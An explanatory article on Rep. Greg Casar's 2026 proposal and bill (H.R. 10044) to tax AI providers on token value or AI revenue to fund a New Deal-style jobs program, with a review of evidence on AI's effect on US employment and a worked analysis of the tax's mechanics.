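# Greg Casar's proposal to tax AI and fund a New Deal-style jobs program

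## What did Greg Casar propose in May 2026?

Greg Casar, a Democratic US representative from Texas, proposed in May 2026 that the federal government tax artificial intelligence and spend the money on jobs for unemployed Americans. His model was the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the New Deal agency that employed jobless Americans from 1935 to 1943. Casar made the case in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an op-ed that The American Prospect, a progressive political magazine, published on May 28. In August he and two colleagues turned the idea into a bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044.

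Casar worked as a labor organizer before he ran for office. He then spent seven years on the Austin City Council, according to the San Antonio Report, and entered Congress in 2023. His district runs down Interstate 35 from East Austin to the West Side of San Antonio. Since January 2025 he has chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus. He ran unopposed, according to his office's announcement, *Greg Casar Elected as Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair* (2024). He is the youngest leader the group has had, according to NOTUS's *The Top House Progressive Says Democrats Need a New Economic Message*.

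A caucus in Congress is a voluntary group of members with common aims. It cannot pass anything by itself, but members who vote together can bargain with their party's leaders. The Congressional Progressive Caucus began in 1991 with Bernie Sanders, then in the House, as its first chair. Its members form the left wing of the House Democrats. The caucus says it has nearly 100 members, and Sanders is the only senator. It will have more than 100 members in the Congress that opens in January 2027, when Casar will again be chair and Democrats will hold the House by 260 seats to 175, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *As Democrats take Congress, Greg Casar pitches his caucus’ progressive agenda* (2026).

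### Tokens, providers and two kinds of tax

A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. A short English word is often a single token, and a longer word may be split into several. Companies that sell AI to businesses commonly charge by the token, so they already keep the counts needed to tax tokens.

An AI provider is a company that develops AI models or sells access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers, while a bank that pays Anthropic for a model to sort its customers' emails is a user. Casar's August bill makes a similar distinction. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), it covers companies that develop foundation models or sell access to them. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks.

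An excise tax is a tax on a particular product or activity, like the federal taxes on gasoline and cigarettes. The seller owes it whether or not the business makes a profit. If a provider took in $100 million in a year and spent $150 million, it would owe no corporate income tax, but a 1 percent excise on its sales would still cost it $1 million.

The US payroll tax is a tax on wages that funds Social Security and Medicare. Employers and workers each pay half. Casar emphasizes that an employer who replaces a worker with software stops paying its half for that worker.

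### The argument of the op-ed

Casar began by writing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts unemployment at the level of the Great Depression within five years, and that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates expects that within ten years the world won't need humans "for most things." His office used weaker wording ten weeks later in the press release *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), in which Amodei predicts that AI "could" bring such unemployment.

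As evidence that the layoffs had already begun, Casar said that Intuit, the software company behind TurboTax, was firing thousands of people "citing AI." That is only loosely right. On May 20 Intuit announced that it would cut about 3,000 jobs, 17 percent of its workforce. According to an internal memo described in a Reuters story carried by Allwork.Space, *Intuit to cut 17% of workforce in latest AI-linked tech restructuring* (2026), the company wanted to streamline and to focus more on its main bets, including AI. But the chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, told analysts the same day that "None of it had to do with AI," as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Intuit was moving money toward AI but denied that AI was taking over anyone's work. Whether these count as "AI layoffs" depends on the definition, as does much of the policy argument.

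Casar wrote that layoffs will come whether or not AI is good enough to do the work, because businesses justify their spending on AI by promising to spend less on labor, and AI firms sell their products on the same promise. This claim about employers' plans is fairly plausible, but a company that replaces workers with software that cannot do their jobs may soon have to hire again, and a federal program would not need to replace those jobs.

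Casar thought the federal government had done nothing in response. The only major AI proposal to advance in that Congress was a failed attempt to stop states from regulating the industry. He wanted Congress to pass an AI tax immediately, both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs.

The tax would apply to both tokens and computing power, including the computing power used to train models. Casar added computing power because it is harder to redefine than tokens, which have no fixed size. With a tax on tokens alone, a provider could halve its tax bill by redesigning its system so that each token covered twice as much text, while still doing the same work.

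The government already taxes profits, but Casar argued for taxing AI use as well because employers may dismiss workers years before AI companies show a profit, and a profits tax would raise nothing in the meantime. This argument has some merit. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey of tax options from Vanderbilt University, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Asad Ramzanali is not a neutral source, since Casar's office quotes him in support of the bill. In an August interview with DealBook, the New York Times business newsletter, Casar also said that a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas its AI use should grow as unemployment grows (excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*).

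That last step is the weak one, because token counts measure how much people use AI, and many uses threaten nobody's job. A surge in students' homework questions would raise tax revenue without causing layoffs, while a small, cheap model that replaced a large call center might raise very little. AI use is an imperfect measure of job losses, though probably a better one than corporate profits.

Providers, not consumers, would owe the tax. Casar also wanted a higher rate on AI used by big corporations than on AI used by individuals. Providers would then have to sort their sales by type of customer, which is easy enough for a large corporate contract but harder when an employee uses a personal subscription for office work. Casar did not specify either rate, estimate the revenue, or say how many people the jobs program would employ or what it would pay them.

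Casar intended the tax to change employers' behavior as well as raise money. He argued that the tax system favors automation because it taxes wages but not AI, so a company saves payroll tax whenever it replaces a worker with a machine. A tax on AI would begin to reduce that advantage.

The revenue would go to direct job creation, which uses public money to hire unemployed people rather than train them or pay them benefits. Casar mentioned elder care, infrastructure repair and teaching as work that needs doing. He praised the WPA for hiring quickly but acknowledged that it had flaws. He argued that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would not give most Americans what they want, a job worth doing. Speaking to DealBook, he called a small basic income "dystopic." His plan included retraining, but he compared offering only retraining during mass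 unemployment to giving swimming lessons to passengers on the Titanic.

Casar proposed that the government create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, so that AI does not raise the unemployment rate, and adjust the tax rate if the money falls short. He compared this to the Universal Service Fund, a federal program that makes telephone companies subsidize service for low-income households. Regulators reset that fee every quarter to raise the sum the program needs. The fund is a useful model for adjusting a rate but a weaker one for setting the target, because officials can look up the fund's budget, while nobody has a reliable count of the jobs AI has eliminated. Casar's bill avoids this problem by tying the tax rate to the unemployment rate, which the government does measure, though unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI.

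Casar closed by answering objections. He said that if the tax slowed companies' adoption of AI, this would be "a feature as much as a bug," because the delay would give workers time to adapt. He dismissed the worry about competition with China as a race to the bottom. Some executives had recently begun to say that AI would not cause mass job loss after all. Casar said he hoped they were right, but he would rather build systems for a crisis that never comes than face one without them.

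The first of these answers is in tension with the rest of the plan, because a tax that reduces AI use also reduces its own revenue. The two aims are compatible as long as the tax discourages uses that would have eliminated jobs, because the program then has less money but fewer people need work. If the tax discourages harmless or helpful uses, the program loses revenue without any benefit to workers.

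### A tax on AI use, not on layoffs

Casar proposed taxing AI providers on the use of their models, whether or not anyone loses a job. Breitbart, the conservative news site, incorrectly described the plan as a tax on companies that carry out AI-driven layoffs.

The mistake about who would pay comes from Casar's own wording. He wrote that an AI tax should "target the companies that stand to make billions of dollars by ..." and most readers will take those companies to be the employers doing the layoffs. The sentence appears twice in his American Prospect article. The first time, it stands alone near the top, before he has mentioned tokens or explained who would pay. He doesn't say that the tax falls on AI providers until just after the second appearance, well down the page. Casar seems to have meant the firms that sell the software and profit indirectly from layoffs. He confused the point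 again near the end, where he wrote of AI adoption "by the big companies we are taxing," although the companies that adopt AI are mostly the providers' customers.

Other coverage correctly described the proposal as a tax on tokens, the units of data that a model processes. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, did so and reproduced Casar's May 28 social media post about "taxing AI companies to pay for a jobs program." A month later, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) gave the same description.

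Two accounting firms might buy the same amount of AI from the same provider, after which one dismisses fifty clerks and the other keeps its clerks and takes on more clients. Only the first firm would owe a layoff tax. Under Casar's plan, neither firm would owe the government anything. Their provider would owe the same tax on both accounts, and might recover some of it by raising its price to both. For this reason, Ramzanali lists token taxes among the taxes paid by AI companies and their business customers, and lists layoff taxes and surcharges for displaced workers among those paid by employers.

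A tax on use has a large practical advantage because nobody has to prove why a worker was let go. Under a layoff tax, officials would have to decide whether Goodarzi was right that none of Intuit's 3,000 cuts had to do with AI, and every employer in Intuit's position would have a reason to say the same. A tax on use also reaches companies that stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone. It keeps raising money after a wave of layoffs, when the people who lost their jobs may still be looking for work.

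This convenience makes Casar's tax poorly targeted. The tax would not favor an accounting firm that kept its clerks over one that did not. It can protect jobs only by making AI more expensive for everyone, so its effect on any decision to dismiss someone depends on how much the cost of AI matters to that decision.

The confusion also affects how people read the polls. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 survey by Working Families Power, a progressive group, in which 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers. That question describes a tax on employers, so the result is weak evidence that the same voters want a tax on tokens.

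The August bill partly links the tax to job cuts in the case of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, so there may be no provider selling tokens. In that case, the company that deploys the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Breitbart's description is more accurate for these companies, and proving an employer's reasons is again a problem.

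### From op-ed to bill

Casar's op-ed appeared on May 28, 2026, a day after Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called in Time magazine for taxes on AI companies.

On June 24 Casar and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the *AI Workforce Impact Study Act of 2026*, H.R. 9427. The bill contains no tax but would direct the Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, to estimate how many jobs AI has destroyed and created since 2022, and to report within a year of the bill becoming law. The office would also examine gaps in federal data. Existing figures rest largely on the reasons employers choose to give. A 2025 report by Foushee, which her office cites in *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026), counted 54,694 job losses that year with AI as a stated factor, compared with more than 1.1 million announced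 job cuts of all kinds.

Casar introduced H.R. 10044 on August 6, ten weeks after the op-ed and without waiting for the study, with Foushee and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The Congressional Record (2026) gives that date and describes a bill "to impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage" and to set up a Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor. His office's August 7 press release gives that day as the date of introduction, which is why some accounts are a day late. The bill also changed the May proposal's guard against gaming. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, instead of using computing power, the bill collects the larger of a tax on the value of tokens and a tax on AI revenue, at starting rates of 2 and 3 percent.

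## Is AI causing mass unemployment, or about to?

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate, the share of the labor force without a job and looking for one, was 4.0 percent in November 2026. But hiring is weak, and AI is probably making it harder for young people to get their first office jobs. Forecasters disagree about what comes next. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose warning Casar cited, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics.

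### Amodei's warnings

Amodei made his best-known forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. He expected losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, among other fields. He also suggested a 3 percent tax on AI revenue.

The phrase "Great Depression" is Casar's. Amodei did not use it in the Axios interview, or when he wrote about jobs in his January and June 2026 essays. By the standard historical estimate, which counts people in government relief jobs as unemployed, US unemployment peaked at about 25 percent in 1933 and was still about 20 percent in 1935, when the WPA began. The top of Amodei's range therefore matches Depression unemployment, but the bottom matches the 10 percent reached in 2009, after the financial crisis. Casar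 presented the worst case as the prediction. He also extended the timeline by a year, because "the next five years" in his May 2026 op-ed end in 2031, and Amodei's limit was 2030.

In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs but agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. He gave no unemployment forecast in his discussion of jobs. He mentioned 10 to 20 percent as a possible rate of annual economic growth, which readers can easily mistake for an unemployment forecast.

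Amodei spent most of that discussion explaining why he doubted that workers would adapt as they had before. Farm machines at first made each farmer more productive. Once machines did nearly all the work, people moved to factories and then to offices. He thought AI would probably be different because it is improving faster than earlier technologies did, which gives workers less time to adjust. It is also improving at many kinds of mental work at once. A junior analyst who lost a job in finance could once have moved to consulting or law, which call for similar abilities, but AI may cut junior jobs in all three. And AI companies usually fix a model's weaknesses within months, which removes the leftover tasks that have kept people employed alongside machines.

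Amodei allowed up to five years for the job losses because he accepted that businesses adopt new technology slowly, although he expected AI to be able to do most jobs much sooner. He has misjudged this delay before. Early in 2025 he said AI would write up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was 20 to 40 percent, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*.

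Amodei sounded more hopeful on May 5, 2026, three weeks before Casar's op-ed, at a press event with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent grows to fill people's working day, making them ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treated this as a change from his earlier warnings.

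The argument is a version of the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, noticed that total coal use rose after steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. The effect on jobs depends on how much more of the product customers want. Suppose a firm's ten lawyers spend ten hours on each contract, and AI takes over nine of those hours. The firm can keep all ten lawyers only if it gets ten times as many contracts. Lower prices might bring in that much business. Demand for payroll work is less likely to grow that much, because no company needs to pay its staff ten times as often.

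Amodei changed his mind less than it seemed. He had described the same argument in January and rejected it, and in May he immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption." Lichtenberg suggested that either new evidence had persuaded him or gloomy forecasts had become politically damaging for Anthropic.

By June Amodei was gloomier again, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he saw "a decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone did to prevent it. He gave no unemployment rate or date. He published the essay on June 10, the day Anthropic committed $200 million to research on AI's economic effects (Huamani, 2026).

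Anthropic's own papers are vaguer about job losses than its chief executive is. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much." A companion page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets out what the government should do in several scenarios, including a "10% scenario" and one with "unprecedented levels of unemployment," but doesn't say how likely they are. In October Anthropic announced a fund that would hold 5 percent of its shares and could pay for work on job displacement. The company said the pace of AI progress might call for "bolder approaches," according to Liu (2026), in *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

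Amodei's forecasts deserve some weight because he sees new models before the public does, but he has no similar advantage in judging how quickly a hospital or an insurer will reorganize its staff. He told Axios that critics accuse him of hype, and a warning that AI can do most office work also advertises his company's product. But he has used the same warnings to argue for taxes on his own company, which makes marketing a less likely motive.

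### Jobs and layoffs in late 2026

Unemployment is far below Amodei's range, but the November 2026 jobs report was otherwise poor. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labor force, and the rate excludes anyone who is not looking for work.

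The labor force has shrunk by 1 million people in a year. Some of those who left may have given up looking because AI had taken the jobs they wanted, in which case the unemployment rate understates the damage, but not by very much. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so a rate of 4.0 percent means roughly 6.8 million unemployed. If the missing million were all still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6 percent. Reaching 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed people.

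Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong," since most people who want jobs have them. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Both descriptions can be true, because when employers hire and fire few people, a person with a steady job is fairly safe but a new graduate may search for months.

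AI may be one reason for the weak hiring. Employers were also dealing with high interest rates and inflation, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The overall loss came from government, which lost 12,000 jobs while private employers added 6,000. AI also creates some work. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

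One month of payroll figures is weak evidence. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that the monthly change in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March. The government also revises the figures after publication. It first estimated October's gain at 165,000 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026), and a month later it cut its totals for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs.

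Layoff announcements show AI's role more directly, but less reliably. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October and the most for any November since 2022 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November, or 28 percent. That brought the total for January through November to 142,393, about a fifth of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. These figures come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said the employers blaming AI now included insurers and makers of consumer products,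 according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

Employers are so far blaming AI for a larger share of job cuts, but total announced cuts were 41 percent lower than in the first eleven months of 2025, and hiring plans were up 36 percent. If AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale, total layoffs would probably be rising.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's count is similar, at about 193,000 from 2023 through October 2026. Goldman's figure averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. American employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month for all reasons, so AI accounts for well under 1 percent of the total, if the companies' explanations are correct.

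### What the studies of exposed workers found

The national unemployment rate could stay low even if a few occupations were badly hurt, so economists compare workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it cannot. If AI is destroying jobs, the first group should be doing worse.

McCrory made this comparison in an essay he posted on X in July 2026, drawing on 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. He identified occupations in which customers use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate a large share of the tasks. Using federal data, he found that unemployment among people in those occupations had not risen relative to everyone else's. He also did not find a significant effect on the labor market as a whole. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that the unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June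 and that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people.

McCrory works for a company that would pay Casar's tax, and good news about jobs weakens the case for it. But he was publicly contradicting his own chief executive, and anyone can check the federal figures. A more important limitation of his method is that government surveys classify unemployed people by the last job they held. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation, so the comparison misses the people Amodei was most worried about.

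McCrory looked at hiring separately and found that it had softened over the past year for young workers in highly exposed occupations. In an earlier paper, *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), he and Maxim Massenkoff had estimated that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation. That result only just reached statistical significance, the usual standard for ruling out chance, so it needs support from other data.

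The best evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for employers of millions of Americans, to track employment by age and occupation from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the first version, published in August, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to workers the same age in less exposed ones. In the November version, the figure was 16 percent. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

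Interest rates were also rising quickly in late 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford economists accounted for this by comparing workers within the same company at the same time. A slump across a whole software firm should have hurt its accountants and receptionists along with its programmers, so it cannot explain the gap. This is a strong check, but a firm short of money may cut its most junior programmers first, whether or not AI can do their work.

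The Stanford and Anthropic findings are compatible. Employers can hire fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI without raising unemployment there, since many graduates will take other work or stay in school. These young workers are also a small share of a labor force of 170 million. Amodei said that entry-level jobs would go first, so the Stanford results fit the early stages of his forecast, but they fit a limited and lasting change in junior office work equally well.

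### Why nobody has a reliable count

Challenger's figures are based on the reasons employers give for layoffs, and employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers can tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because employees don't like to hear that a machine has replaced their colleagues. Intuit gave the impression both that AI was behind its layoffs and that it wasn't, on the same day. Nobody knows which kind of misreporting is more common, so the true number of layoffs due to AI could be higher or lower than the published one.

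The monthly figures also vary too much to be a good measure of what AI can do. AI-attributed cuts were more than 16 times as high in November as in October, but a few large employers announcing plans at the same time can produce an increase like that. Some plans also take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to use automation to reduce its product supply staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, according to CFi.CN.

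Challenger and Lightcast, a labor-market data company, want employers who cite AI to say which work it changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). This would help because an outsider can check whether software now processes a company's invoices, but can do very little with a general statement about AI and efficiency.

Better explanations of layoffs would still not account for jobs that companies never fill. The Axios journalists who interviewed Amodei expected employers to stop creating positions first, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then lay people off. They disclosed that Axios asks managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves the position. Positions rejected for lack of a good answer don't appear in layoff reports.

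These losses can add up quickly. If a bank has 100 clerks, loses ten a year to retirement and new jobs, and replaces none of them, it will have 70 clerks after three years without laying anyone off. The people it would have hired may not know that AI eliminated those jobs.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. The bank might have closed branches anyway, or AI might have made it so profitable that it opened new ones and hired people to run them. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened by comparing similar workers or companies, and their answers depend on which ones they treat as similar.

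### Bills to improve the data

Casar and Foushee's study bill would have the Government Accountability Office estimate these losses and gains. The agency would break down its figures by region, industry, occupation, sex and race, and examine how employers use AI to monitor workers, according to Foushee's office. Two advocacy groups concerned with AI, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, have endorsed the bill.

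A neutral estimate would be valuable, but the agency's economists would face the same problem as everyone else, with largely the same data. The study would also be a single report, and by the time it appeared, employers would be using newer models than the ones it covered.

Sara Jacobs, who introduced the tax bill with Casar and Foushee, has a separate bill on disclosing layoffs. Companies may be more careful about what they tell the government than about what they tell investors, but an official form cannot establish why a company cut jobs, which was the question with Intuit. A disclosure rule also misses positions that employers decided not to fill, unless it requires them to report those too. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act is another proposal for better information about AI and employment.

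Amodei also wants better data, and complained in January that the government lacks detailed, frequent figures on which firms and industries are adopting AI. Such figures would probably be more useful than better layoff reports, because economists could check whether companies that adopt AI shrink their workforces more than similar companies that don't, without relying on anyone's explanation for the layoffs.

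### What the data can say about stronger AI

All of these studies measure the effects of AI that employers had already adopted. Companies need time to buy a new system, test it and reorganize work around it, so jobs figures for November 2026 mostly reflect decisions about earlier, weaker models. The figures are good evidence that those models did not cause mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence about the effects of models that can do a whole job.

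McCrory expects people to remain necessary for some time because AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged," meaning a model may do one task brilliantly and fail at the next. He found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task. People still have to direct the work and catch mistakes, and those who know their field well get better results from AI.

Amodei in effect replies that the gaps do not last. Customers report what a model does badly, and the company collects examples and trains the next model on them. This is the two men's main disagreement, and it matters for employment. The law firm with ten times as many contracts can keep all its lawyers as long as each contract still needs an hour of a lawyer's time. If AI learns to do that work too, new business will not save their jobs. Employment could therefore look healthy until shortly before it falls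 steeply.

The last hour of work may be harder to automate than the first nine, because some clients will want a person to take responsibility and some work depends on human contact. Amodei said he was a little less certain about the value of a "human touch" than about his other arguments, but he still doubted that it could provide work for nearly everyone.

The forecasts are easier to reconcile than the theories. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Amodei's original forecast runs until May 2030, so both could be right. McCrory also conceded that standard economic models allow for much greater disruption if AI begins to automate innovation.

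Other forecasts fall between mild change and serious trouble. As McCrory noted, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth through 2034 for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support staff, which is far short of a collapse in white-collar work. Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, thinks the economy is settling into a "new normal" in which output grows mainly because workers produce more, with few new jobs. The public is more pessimistic. In a Pew survey from August, cited by Liu, 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next two years, though the public has no special knowledge of what AI will do. EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) reports that 56 percent of managers in a November poll expected their own employers to cut staff in early 2027, but they were predicting layoffs of any kind, not only those caused by AI.

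Unemployment of 10 percent or more by 2030 is possible, but it would require a much faster change than anything in the employment data so far. A government can prepare for that outcome without thinking it likely. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), a paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Casar makes a similar argument, and his bill ties the tax rate to unemployment so that the response would grow if job losses do. But that link is poorly suited to the harm researchers have found so far, because a graduate who cannot get a first office job and works in a coffee shop instead counts as employed.

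## How would the tax in Casar's bill work?

Each year, every covered AI provider would pay the larger of two amounts: 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models processed, or 3 percent of its AI revenue, including certain dealings with affiliated companies. Both rates would rise when unemployment rises. At the starting rates, most providers would probably pay the revenue-based amount, although the U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage." Amodei suggested the same 3 percent rate in 2025.

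### Who would pay, and from when

The tax would apply to companies that develop foundation models, sell access to them or modify them, according to a summary of the House bill by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. PolicyRisk describes these companies as "certain firms" with "large" models, and Casar's office calls them "big AI companies," but neither gives a minimum revenue or model size.

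The cutoff matters because many small companies modify models. For example, a startup might further train an existing model on dental records to answer dentists' questions. If it had $200,000 a year in AI revenue, it would owe $6,000 in tax and might spend another $6,000 on an accountant to value its tokens. A high threshold would spare such companies and cost the government very little.

When companies resell AI, the tax could apply more than once. Suppose a provider sells $100 of AI to a legal software company, which modifies the model and sells the service to a law firm for $300. If both sellers owe 3 percent of their revenue, the government collects $3 from the first and $9 from the second, for a total of $12, or 4 percent of the final price. A longer chain of sellers would raise that share. Countries with a value-added tax avoid this by giving each business credit for the tax its suppliers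 have already paid. Casar's tax would need a similar credit, or a rule that only one company in the chain pays.

The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. An exclusion is easy to justify for a university that studies how models behave. It is harder to justify for nonprofit hospitals, because they employ many billing clerks and schedulers, and excluding everything they buy would exempt much of the office work that AI may replace. An exclusion based on use also requires the provider to know how its customers use the model.

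The tax would apply to transactions starting one year after the bill became law. The Treasury would need much of that year to write the rules with the Commerce and Labor departments. The Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in what PolicyRisk calls "extraordinary national emergencies." A war or a pandemic would presumably qualify, and mass unemployment caused by AI might too. In that case, an administration that disliked the tax could suspend it when the jobs program most needed the money.

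### The larger of two amounts

Ramzanali lists a token tax and an AI revenue tax as separate options, and Casar's bill combines them. If V is the fair market value of the tokens a company's models process in a year, and R is its AI revenue plus the affiliate dealings that the bill covers, then at the starting rates:

Tax = the larger of 0.02 × V and 0.03 × R

A company with R of $40 billion and tokens worth $50 billion would owe $1.2 billion, because the revenue measure ($1.2 billion) is larger than the token measure ($1 billion). If its tokens were worth $70 billion, the token measure would be $1.4 billion, and the company would owe that instead.

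The two measures, 3 percent of revenue and 2 percent of token value, are equal when token value is 1.5 times revenue. For this company, that means tokens worth $60 billion. A provider that charged the market price for every token would never reach that ratio, because its token value would equal its revenue.

A company can exceed the 1.5 ratio by giving AI away or using it internally. Many providers offer a free chatbot or sell subscriptions so cheaply that heavy users get far more than they pay for. Some also run their own models on internal work, such as writing software. In effect, a provider could give away or use internally an amount of AI worth half its AI revenue before its tax went up. For example, a provider that sells $10 billion of AI at market prices and gives away another $4 billion worth would owe $300 million, the same as if it had given away nothing. If it gave away $8 billion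 worth instead, its tokens would be worth $18 billion and it would owe $360 million.

The token measure is in tension with Casar's wish in May to tax big corporations' AI use more heavily than individuals' use. Corporate customers mostly pay for their tokens, while the users of free chatbots are mostly individuals. The measure would therefore add most to the tax on companies that offer free chatbots to the public.

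In describing the token measure, Casar's office refers to the tokens that companies "sell," while PolicyRisk refers to the tokens they process. If only sold tokens counted, free and internal use would not count, and the measure would matter only to a company that charged less than two-thirds of the market price, so there would be little reason to include it. PolicyRisk's description is therefore more plausible, and the examples here follow it.

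Fair market value, a standard concept in tax law, is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For most tokens it is fairly easy to find, because providers publish their prices. If a provider charges businesses $5 per million tokens and its free chatbot processes 400 trillion tokens in a year, the free tokens are worth $2 billion at that price. But large customers get discounts, and the provider would argue for the discounted price. A model that a company builds for its own staff has no price, so officials would have to estimate one from similar models. They already make similar estimates for the prices that branches of a multinational company charge each other, and companies dispute those estimates for years.

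Affiliate dealings belong in R because some AI developers are part of larger groups. Ramzanali notes that xAI, for instance, is part of SpaceX. Suppose a group's AI company sells $1 billion of AI to outsiders and $3 billion to its sister companies. It would owe $30 million if only outside sales counted, but $120 million if affiliate dealings counted too, the same as an independent company selling $4 billion of AI.

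### What counts as a token?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the center-right American Action Forum think tank, argued that nobody could reliably say what one token is. He said data can be divided and rearranged without limit, and "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." His comments, published in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) ten days before Casar's op-ed, were about token taxes in general.

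Holtz-Eakin's objection is strong against a tax of a fixed amount per token, such as the one Tom Steyer proposed as a candidate for governor of California. Steyer's tax would charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process. Models split text differently, so the same page might be 500 tokens for one company and 700 for another. The second company would owe 40 percent more for processing that page, which would give its engineers a good reason to redesign the model's tokens.

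The objection is much weaker against Casar's bill, which taxes the tokens' value. A provider that makes each token cover twice as much text can also charge about twice as much per token, so V hardly changes. Existing federal excise taxes include both per-unit taxes and taxes on value. The gasoline tax is a fixed 18.4 cents a gallon, so it depends on an agreed definition of a gallon, while the tax on domestic airline tickets is a percentage of the fare.

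In his DealBook interview, which TaxProf Blog excerpted, Casar said he included revenue to stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token." Taxing the value of tokens already removes most of the incentive to do that. The revenue measure is more useful as a check on valuation, since a provider that assigns its tokens a very low value must still pay 3 percent of its revenue from customers.

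The bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Almost anything in a computer fits that definition, including the pixels in a photograph. This breadth is useful because a company could not avoid the tax by inventing a new unit under another name. Ordinary software is not taxed as long as it does not involve a foundation model.

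Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona took a different approach in his Make AI Work for Americans Act, which puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Leahey (2026) lists this among the bill's "odd choices." A kilobyte is the same size for everyone, but a 10,000-word contract takes up about 60 kilobytes as plain text, or 6 units, while an ordinary 3-megabyte phone photo is about 300 units. By this measure, a model that identifies a bird in the photo does 50 times as much processing as one that reviews the contract, although only the contract review is work a lawyer might have been paid to do.

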